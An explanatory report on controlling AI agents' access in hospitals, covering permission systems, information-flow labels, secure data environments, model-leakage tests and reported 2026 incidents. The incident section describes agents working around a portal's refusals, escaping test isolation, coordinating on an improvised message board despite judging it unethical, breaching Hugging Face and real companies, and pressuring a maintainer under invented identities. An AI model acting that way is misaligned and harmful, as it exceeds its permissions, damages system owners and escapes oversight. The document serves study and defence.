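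A lost reply causes a similar problem. If a robot requests a dose from the hatch and gets no reply, the hatch may or may not have released it. Ordinary software repeats the request with the same identifier so that the hatch can recognise the duplicate. After a timeout, an AI agent may instead request two half doses or go to another hatch, and the identifier then no longer matches. Cancelling the agent's permission blocks the second attempt but doesn't show whether the first one released the dose. Until the hatch confirms the outcome, the record should list the dose as possibly released.

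### Blocked work and tired approvers

Each of these checks can stop legitimate work. A rule that is too narrow can keep a robot out of the lift it needs when its usual one has failed, and a faulty mapping can hide the part of the page the user asked about. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining the mappings the most significant practical limitation of their system. They wrote one for Outlook's calendar without Microsoft's help, so outsiders can do the work, but Microsoft has no duty to warn them before it changes the page.

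Organisations can reduce the effort by fixing a few rules for all tasks. With Progent, for example, a hospital can forbid any email to an outside address, and no policy a model writes later can override that rule, so the remaining rules matter less. But a fixed rule also blocks the rare legitimate case, such as a referral to another hospital, unless someone has made an exception for it in advance.

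Asking a person in doubtful cases avoids both problems until the questions become too frequent. People who have to approve request after request tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. None of these studies measured it with real users. The closest evidence is that only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo added permissions and so needed approval. If a hospital's agents produced 1,000 updates a day, staff would still have to answer 60 questions, nearly all about harmless requests, and would have little reason to expect the next one to be an attack.

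Shi and colleagues' automatic approval is equivalent to a user too tired to refuse anything. With it, attacks succeeded in 1.0% of cases, compared with none under a perfect reviewer, so fatigue made little difference in that test. It would matter more with a weaker rule-writing model, because the approver would then be the main defence.

AC4A lets the user choose how to handle refusals. The agent can ask for the missing permission, look for a way around it, or have a language model draft the permission for the user to confirm. In a fourth mode, which Sharma and Grossman call YOLO, the model grants the permission itself. They say this mode provides no security beyond a log of what the agent allowed itself.

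Another approach saves people's attention for the actions that could do the most harm. In Chepuri and Srivastava's design, the number of approvals depends on a risk score. Driving along a public corridor needs only the operator's signature, entering a restricted room also needs a supervisor's, and handling hazardous material may need several people's. Each approval covers one specific action, so permission to enter one restricted room doesn't cover the others. However, the supervisor has to be reachable, and at night the wait may be far longer than all the computer's checks combined.

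Zhou and Zhang propose asking once for a group of related operations and reusing the answer as long as its conditions hold. This reduces the number of questions but makes permissions last longer. In AC4A, permissions last until the user removes them, so an agent that got permission to move one appointment can later delete another on the same day. Permissions that expire after a single use would prevent this but require a new question for every appointment.

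## Working inside a restricted data area and taking results out

An AI agent can pass every check on its actions and still reveal data through its results. The output check is meant to catch these leaks. For example, if a hospital lets an agent study 50,000 patient records, each read may be permitted, but an outsider may be able to use the resulting summary or trained model to learn about a patient whose record they could not have opened.

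### A secure research environment

Health authorities and statistics offices often let researchers analyse sensitive data only in a secure research environment, a set of computers that the data doesn't leave. A project typically runs like this:

1. The researcher applies, and the authority approves the project and the people.
2. Staff load the data the project needs, usually without names and other direct identifiers.
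3. The researcher logs in with two factors and works on the environment's own computers, which log the work.
4. The researcher needs permission to bring in anything else, such as a program, another dataset or a language model.
5. The researcher submits each result to the airlock, which is the environment's output check.
6. A checker who is independent of the researcher releases the result or returns it for changes.
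7. The researcher's access ends on a set date.

An agent whose model runs on a supplier's server can't work under these rules, because its prompts would carry patient data past the airlock. The model has to run inside the restricted environment. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes such a design for clinical data at the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. The medical institution runs the model and the access controls, and the centre supplies encrypted computing resources but can't see what happens on them.

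The 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space requires research on health data to take place in a secure environment with an airlock, according to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026). The responsible body must review each download so that only non-personal data leaves. The EU's AI Act lets developers use personal data in some supervised test projects if they keep it in an isolated environment and don't share any personal data created there with outsiders. Both sets of rules cover AI models developed inside these environments, but Brännvall and colleagues mention no separate rules for agents that work there.

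### A classified network

A classified network holds documents for people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work. Data enters and leaves only at controlled transfer points. In a typical design:

1. Staff scan an incoming file on a separate computer.
2. The file passes through a data diode, which carries signals in only one direction. Many diodes have a light source on one side and only a light sensor on the other.
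3. Inside, each document has a classification label, and the network shows users only what their clearance and duties allow.
4. To send a file out, a user submits it to a guard, a program that accepts a few simple formats, checks the label and looks for hidden content.
5. An authorized person reads the file and approves its release.

An agent on this network also needs a locally installed model, and each new version has to come in through the transfer point. Getting the agent's work out is harder. If the agent reads one secret paragraph and forty public pages, its report counts as secret, because nobody can be sure which sentences the paragraph influenced. To release the public part, someone has to check the report line by line or have the agent rewrite it without the secret paragraph.

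### Permission for each document

People inside a restricted data area rarely all have the same permissions. An agent that answers their questions usually relies on retrieval, in which a program splits the documents into passages and stores a list of numbers representing each passage's meaning. When a question arrives, the program finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and adds them to the model's context.

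With document-level permissions, the search returns only passages from documents that the person asking is allowed to open. The filter has to run before the model reads the passages, for the same reason that passwords have to stay out of the model's context.

The search index can undo this protection. The program that builds it has to read every document, so the index becomes a second copy of everything. If the index doesn't record who may read each passage, a porter's question could bring up a psychiatric note. Recorded permissions can also be out of date. If a nurse leaves ward 6 at noon and the index updates its permissions at midnight, then for twelve hours she can't open the ward's records but can still get answers drawn from them. The search can prevent this by checking each passage's permissions at the source, but this takes longer.

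A memory shared between users causes a similar problem. Suppose a pharmacist asks why a patient's medicine has changed, and the agent saves the answer. When a porter asks about the same patient, the agent may retrieve that answer, which is no longer linked to the restricted record. Zhou and Zhang point out that a stored result can remain available after access to its source has ended. They also distinguish permission to read a document from permission to pass it on, which a filter on reading doesn't control.

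### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each value and carries it over to everything derived from that value. The label can be the set of people who may read the value. If the agent derives z from x and y, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, combine this with a rule for sending. The agent may send data d to a set of recipients R only if

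R ⊆ readers(d)

Suppose a hospital agent summarises two notes about a patient:

| Text | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Note on side effects | Nurses and pharmacists |
| Note on a planned change of dose | Pharmacists and doctors |
| Summary of both | Pharmacists |

If the agent tries to send the summary to the doctors, the gate blocks it because the summary may contain something from the note on side effects. The agent could write the doctors a separate summary of the other note, but only in a context that never contained the note on side effects. If the agent adds a third note that only doctors may read, no one is allowed to read all three notes, so nobody may receive the summary.

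The rule has to be this strict because nobody can reliably trace which parts of a model's input shaped which words of its output. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), we can for now only assume that the output carries every label on the input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists finer labelling as an open problem, because a model processes its context as one stream of word fragments that may mix several sources.

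Another label records whether a value is trusted. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. An agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if it decided to do so in a trusted context. This protects against prompt injection.

In Kolluri and colleagues' tests, the agent could send data if the call satisfied either the rule on readers or the rule on trust. If a nurse asked in a trusted context, the agent could therefore send the summary to the doctors even though the rule on readers forbids it. This makes sense for a personal assistant whose user may share their own mail. A hospital that wants the rule on readers to bind its staff would have to remove the exception for trusted requests.

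### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

If an agent reads everything into one context, a single outside email makes the whole context untrusted and blocks most further actions. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, avoid this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The software stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, or it can ask a second model that has no tools to summarise the text into a new variable.

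CaMeL's planner writes a complete program before it sees any data, so the data cannot change the program. An interpreter then runs the program and labels each value with the sources that influenced it and the readers allowed to see it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe this scheme formally in *The LLMbda Calculus*. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the use of a subset of Python, because some of Python's features make it difficult to guarantee where information flows.

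FIDES is more flexible. Its planner may open a variable, but the planner's context then takes on the variable's label. The planner can also query the second model and restrict the answer to a fixed set, such as yes or no to whether any email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, which leaves little room for an injected instruction. But Zhou and Zhang note that one bit is enough to do damage if the question is whether a confidential draft may leave the organisation.

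### Security and lost work

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the set of tasks and attacks that Shi and colleagues also used for Progent. After removing misjudged cases, the researchers counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent. FIDES reduced this to 21 by hiding text and to zero by also enforcing the policies. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed without an attack.

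| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies enforced | FIDES, policies enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES lost almost half of the banking and Slack tasks. Some of this loss was intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. GPT-4o also confused variable names and opened variables unnecessarily. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

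No attacks succeeded, but that result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A hospital doesn't have a list of future attacks, so it would have to either mark more of its data as untrusted and get less work done, or risk trusting the wrong source. *SPA* (2026), which applies information-flow control to agents that persist from one request to the next, adds that systems with more detailed rules also depend on someone writing every tool's policy correctly.

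Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, think that comparisons of completed tasks understate the benefit of these systems, because in practice an agent without such controls asks a person to approve each consequential action. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks without needing any approval, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their own system, PRUDENTIA, completed 59.1%, because its planner takes the policies into account.

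PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a whole text. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the user endorses it once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed an average of 19.2 human decisions over all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The tests assumed that people decide correctly. If a user misses an injected eleventh task, endorsing the email makes that task trusted too.

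Newer models have made AgentDojo's standard attacks a poor test of these defences. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tested four recent models on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, and all four resisted all 105 attacks even without policies. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case in their own system, ELBA, by making any part of the agent that read an injected instruction carry it out. In ELBA, the agent writes its actions as a program, and the software checks the program against the policies. They ran each model 735 times with policies and 735 times without.

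| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with policies | Tasks completed, without → with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% → 0% | 71% → 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37% → 0% | 76% → 42% |
| GPT 5.4 | 16% → 0% | 76% → 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27% → 0% | 67% → 40% |

The policies stopped every attack but also kept the agent from finishing 33% to 44% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced policies, so the loss depends a lot on the design. The test used only one of AgentDojo's four kinds of task.

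An outsider can also extract private data without injecting any instructions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) examined agents instructed to ask for consent before sharing private data. This safeguard works only if the model recognises a request for such data. The researchers disguised requests as ordinary teamwork, inferred private details from what the agent refused to change, or split a request across separate channels. Against one of the most detailed sets of instructions, they obtained 43.8% to 75.6% of the protected items.

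Shim and colleagues' defence, FLOWSEAL, labels records by owner and runs a check outside the agent's own model whenever the agent tries to write or share something. Across all their tests, it limited leakage to at most 3.3% of protected items. Agents using it completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% completed with the best competing defence. Part of the check still relies on a language model, which compares the proposed text with the protected records and could miss a vague allusion. The researchers also exclude prompt injection and compromised tools, so their results cover only some of the risks a hospital agent faces.

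### Tables, summaries and web requests

Labels are useful when the recipients are known, but a published result can reach anyone, so it has to be checked at the airlock to see whether it still reveals something about an individual. De-identified records may not identify anyone to a researcher who can't bring other data into the restricted area. But Brännvall and colleagues explain that a model trained on those records isn't automatically anonymous outside, where recipients may have information the researcher lacked.

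Checkers have long-standing rules for tables, such as a minimum number of people behind each figure. But several permitted results can reveal more together than separately. Suppose the minimum is ten. One table shows 12 infected patients on a ward, and another, made after one patient went home, shows 11. If nothing else changed, that patient was infected.

These rules don't work for a written summary, which may identify someone as "a retired judge with a rare blood disease" without giving a name. A checker can catch this by reading carefully, but an agent can produce far more text than the checker has time to read. A manipulated agent could also hide data in its choice of words while the text looks perfectly normal. Choosing between two equally suitable words 33 times can encode 33 bits, enough to single out one person among more than eight billion.

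A web request can carry data out even when the agent is only looking something up. If the agent searches a public website for a rare disease and a patient's age, the website receives both. An environment can block all web requests and provide local copies of reference works instead. If it allows requests to approved addresses, it also has to check what the requests contain, because an approved website can still receive patient data.

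### Testing a trained model

A trained model is harder to check than a table or text. A simple model with a few coefficients resembles a table of averages, but one with billions of weights can retain details of individual training records, and nobody can find these details by reading the weights.

Brännvall and colleagues cite interviews covering twenty secure environments, none of which had guidelines, mature processes or tools for checking trained models. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) reports that researchers in British environments could train models but not take them out, so others could not reproduce their results.

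The most widely studied test is membership inference, which tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, showing that someone's record was in the data reveals the diagnosis. With LiRA, one of the leading methods, the test could run as follows:

1. Before training, staff set aside a random part of the data and never give it to the researcher.
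2. The researcher trains the model on the rest.
3. Staff train many reference models, each on a random half of all the data, so each record is in the training data of about half of them.
4. For each record, staff measure how well the researcher's model fits it, and compare this with the reference models that did and didn't train on it.
5. If the fit looks more like that of the models that trained on the record, the test flags the record.
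6. Staff compare the share of flagged records in the training data with the share in the data they set aside.

The random split in step 1 is important because without it, the test can measure differences between the two groups of records instead of what the model has retained. In eight published test collections, the training records differed so much from the comparison records that a method that didn't use the model did better than the attacks under study.

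SACRO-ML, a software package for secure environments, warns researchers about risky settings before training and runs attacks, including LiRA, on the trained model. Findata, the Finnish authority for the secondary use of health and social data, relies on a questionnaire about how the researcher built the model and plans to use it, and only one of its many questions covers attack testing. A questionnaire takes little effort and may be enough for a very simple model, but it doesn't measure what the model reveals.

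### What the tests miss

A test can pass a model that exposes a few people. Suppose the test wrongly flags one record in 1,000, and the model has 1,000 training records. Even if the model reveals nothing, the test will flag about one record by chance. Suppose also that the checker rejects a model only if chance alone would produce that many flags less than 5% of the time. Rejection then requires at least four flags. A model that fully exposes two patients produces two flags, plus about one more by chance. If the errors are independent, the total stays below four about 74% of the time, and the checker releases the model.

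Such patients are even easier to miss in an average over all records, because the most exposed records are often unusual. GRAIMATTER, a set of recommendations for British environments, therefore advises against relying on averages alone.

Removing the most exposed records can expose others. In an experiment that Brännvall and colleagues describe, researchers removed the most exposed tenth of the records and trained new models on the rest. Some records that had been safe were now exposed, probably because they had become the most unusual ones left.

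A failed attack may also mean only that the attack was weak. Brännvall and colleagues want testers to validate their methods on models with a known leak, as laboratories do with samples of known content, and to report the smallest leak that a test can detect. This is sensible, but theirs is a position paper and doesn't evaluate any tests. Membership inference also doesn't cover every danger. In some cases, researchers have reconstructed a significant part of the training data from a model's weights.

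Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on a particular attack. The training process adds random noise so that one person's data can change the result only slightly. In its simplest form, the process M has to satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set of possible results S and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data. A smaller ε gives more protection. With ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags one outsider in 1,000 can correctly flag at most 2.7 training records in 1,000, assuming one record per person. With ε = 8, the guarantee would allow it to flag almost all of them. The real risk may be far below this limit, but proving a strict limit for a large model often requires so much noise that its predictions become too imprecise.

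### Releasing the weights or only the answers

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they leave the restricted area. If someone publishes a stronger attack two years later, anyone with a copy of the weights can use it on the model. The alternative is to keep the model inside and let outsiders send it questions. The operator can then limit the number of questions, restrict the answers or shut the service down, although recipients keep the answers they already have.

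Users can easily get around per-user limits by opening more accounts. Brännvall and colleagues cite an AI company that discovered about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had exchanged over 16 million messages with its models to imitate them. A test that assumes an attacker has only one user's allowance can therefore underestimate how much the attacker could learn.

Some models may be too dangerous to release even if they reveal no personal information. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes keeping the most hazardous biological data in secure research environments and banning the export of model weights trained on it. Checkers would also screen other outputs for dangerous genetic sequences and laboratory instructions, which an ordinary privacy check could miss because they contain no personal data.

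## Incidents in which AI agents entered systems without permission

In 2026, AI agents entered computer systems without the owners' permission. Their developers or testers had given them tasks, and the agents went further than anyone had intended. Nobody had hijacked them, unlike in Kirk and Daly's staged token theft.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. Between four and five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United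 States), it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Researchers use the portal to look up aggregate figures.

Services Australia's Medicare web portal refused some of an OpenAI agent's requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "found a way around those blocks" (quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). It got in through an ageing server that accepted instructions through its public page without an account or password. The agent read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Services Australia rated the impact as low.

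Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, during a search through billions of past runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it. OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

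In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of unintended actions by its agents.

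Early official statements played down the agent's other visits. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the contact with three other government sites appeared to be "entirely normal". One of the three was the Institute of Health and Welfare, where the agent tried to get non-public data, according to the later timeline.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident but didn't release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check the review's explanation of why government systems missed the breach, which Albanese had said the investigation would examine (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). One recommendation is to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI incidents within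 a fixed time. This creates no new duty yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Another recommendation is to consider options for criminal penalties, including a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their AI models from causing harm.

HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but the evidence it gives doesn't establish this. The federal police said only that they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

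### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must attack a practice program and retrieve a secret string. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent caused most of the trouble, although agents using the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

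The agents worked in isolated virtual computers with no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages from an internet-connected server inside OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used previously unknown flaws in the server to get online. They then found login details that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed, as well as further flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production server processes, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

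Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July. By then it had missed several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasised. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

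| Date | What staff or monitors saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging notes with others and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July alert didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Scanning inside the research network, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | An outage of the package server and signs that someone had taken it over | Closed the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
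| 19 July | Unusual activity by the server's accounts | Began stopping the tests |

The agents had a new route to the internet on 8 July, one day after testing resumed.

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at the company and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, over 90% joined quickly, even though their written reasoning acknowledged that the activity was out of scope and unethical.

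The two accounts differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI says the search for solutions was a main motive. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked, since many already had the secret string but expected the program to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so attacking Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

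The outside inquiry was short, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark. They did not check OpenAI's own report.

### Three organisations and Anthropic's models

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its past test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each model had to find a secret hidden on another machine in a fictional network. The prompt described everything as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

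Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. The fictional company it was assigned to attack had the same name as a real website. In four runs, the agent couldn't reach the practice target and attacked the real company instead, obtaining credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it continued.

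Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, which removed it after about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year 2026.

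In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the system had nothing to do with the exercise.

The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Anthropic discovered them on 23 and 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its announcement hadn't noticed anything.

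### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI left internet access on so that agents could download tools. To measure the models' full ability, it also had the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous hacking requests) switched off. In ten runs (about 8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

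The agents didn't break out of their isolated computers, since the connection was already open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

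The total of 8% hides large differences between the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

For Mythos 5, the share was about 21%. For the five other models, zero incidents in 44 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%, even if the runs were independent. The runs weren't entirely independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were also part of a single line of activity by one agent.

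A hospital can't use these figures to estimate how often its own agent would misbehave. The agents were told to break into something, and a public version of the model would normally have had its filters on. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, and it doesn't know how far the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

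The test does show that a model pursuing a task can deceive people without being told to. Open internet connections are also common in everyday use, for instance by shopping assistants. Even a far lower rate could matter in practice. If, hypothetically, one errand in 10,000 led to an unauthorized action, a hospital group whose agents ran 2,000 errands a day would average one such action every five days.

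### Faulty gates or searching agents

These cases can be read as ordinary configuration failures, which any program would have exposed. Anthropic's models used an open connection, and the companies they entered had weak passwords or pages that required no login. The Medicare server was outdated, and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated". AISI had chosen to leave internet access on. At OpenAI, agents could reach a server that was connected to the internet, and the login details for Hugging Face were already public.

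Anthropic considers its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). Anthropic has a commercial interest in this explanation, but it is worth taking seriously because the agent was falsely told in the prompt that it had no internet access, which gave it some grounds for treating a real company as part of the exercise. The explanation works less well for Opus 4.7. Anthropic writes that models which recognised a system as real continued because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but it describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

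Anthropic also thinks that a prompt that clearly listed permitted and forbidden systems would probably have kept Claude off the internet. AISI's test gives some reason to doubt this. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt identified the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, though it didn't explain how agents could use the internet.

A human attacker or a program designed to scan for weaknesses might have found many of the gaps in the 2026 cases, but ordinary software with a different job probably would not have, so "any program" is too broad. A backup program accidentally connected to the internet would keep sending files to the one address in its settings, and the mistake might go unnoticed for years. The flaws in Aethon's hospital robots were open to anyone on the right network, but it took a curious person to find them.

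The other reading is that an agent searching for ways to finish its task will get in through small security gaps. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. The security researcher Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

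OpenAI's figures on hard tasks are the best quantitative evidence for this reading. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer also joined the board more often. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

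In early July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, but agents found another within a day of the restart. Closing the route a fixed program used would normally have been enough to stop it.

Most agents, however, stayed within their permissions. Anthropic found only six bad runs among 141,006, but it didn't report how many of the others had an open connection, so the rate among runs that had one could be much higher. Some agents on OpenAI's message board refused to take part in the attack. In Anthropic's review, only the newest of the three models stopped by itself. This may mean that training is improving, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

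Training can also make the problem worse. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs for its research model, and that some of these attempts had earned a reward. The model's tendency to search for gaps may therefore be partly a habit that training reinforced, and other capable agents may not share it to the same degree.

The second reading explains more of the evidence. If the open connection alone had been responsible at AISI, all the models should have misused it at similar rates, but Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs and five other models in none of 44. The comparison isn't clean, because the mistakes in the prompts may not have affected all models equally. The first reading is still right that closing the gap would have prevented the entry, whatever the agent was trying to do.

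In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI's models attacked infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the standing instructions and software of its commercial products. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved this monitoring with hindsight from the incident, so a different kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch.

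The Medicare case is probably the most relevant to everyday use, even though its impact was low. The other agents had been told to attack a practice target and could mistake a real one for it. The Medicare agent was only asked to look up medical spending figures, yet it still worked around a refusal. It also ran without the safeguards of a public product, so it is unclear whether those would have stopped it.

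## Testing and certifying the gates

The Medicare portal refused some of the agent's requests, and it would have earned a perfect score on a test of only those requests. But the agent got in another way, and nobody in Australia noticed. A test of a gate therefore has to measure more than whether the gate can refuse a request.

### Five measurements

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 requests to the gates around the hospital pharmacy, 400 of them forbidden and 600 permitted, and gets these invented results:

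| Measure | What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful admissions | Forbidden requests that a gate lets through | 2 of 400 |
| Wrongful refusals | Permitted requests that a gate turns down | 9 of 600 |
| Coverage | Ways to reach the medicine that pass an enforcement point | 7 of 8 |
| Time to revoke | Time from cancelling a permission until the last gate stops accepting it | 95 seconds |
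| Completeness of the log | Test requests that appear in the log | 988 of 1,000 |

A count of wrongful admissions means little without a count of wrongful refusals, because a hatch that never opens has no wrongful admissions. The tester also has to decide what counts as an admission. If a robot opens the ward door with a valid permission and a stranger follows it in, the access system has decided correctly, but someone without permission has still entered. To include the stranger, the tester has to count everyone who goes through the doorway, not just the access requests.

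Coverage of seven out of eight routes can still leave the gate open, because the eighth might be a service port that opens the hatch without any check. Attackers choose their own route, so one unguarded port can make the other seven results irrelevant. The total also includes only the routes the tester knows about. On the TUG robots, a list based on the official control page would have missed the channel that accepted commands from anyone. The tester therefore has to scan the network and inspect the wiring as well as read the documentation.

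To measure the time to revoke, the tester cancels the robot's permission and has the robot keep requesting entry at every gate. The result is the slowest gate's time, because an average would hide a door that has lost its connection and accepts the old token until it expires. A delay is more harmful with software than with a person, because an agent that sends ten requests a second can send 950 more during a 95-second delay.

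The 12 requests missing from the log may be harmless gaps, but if they all arrived while the network was down, an attacker could avoid being logged by disrupting the network first. The tester can also compare the log with an independent count, such as the number of times the door's position switch registered an opening.

### Access that nobody has used yet

An agent with far too much access may behave perfectly throughout a test. Zhou and Zhang therefore propose measuring the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as the violations a tester observes. If E is the set of effects that the controls allow and P the set that the user and the organisation have permitted, the excess is

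E \ P

that is, everything in E that isn't in P. Suppose the delivery agent needs one bed number but holds a token for all 1,200 fields in the ward's records. It reads the bed number and stops. The tester observes no violations, but the excess is 1,199 fields. With a token for that one field, the excess would be zero, although the agent's behaviour would look the same.

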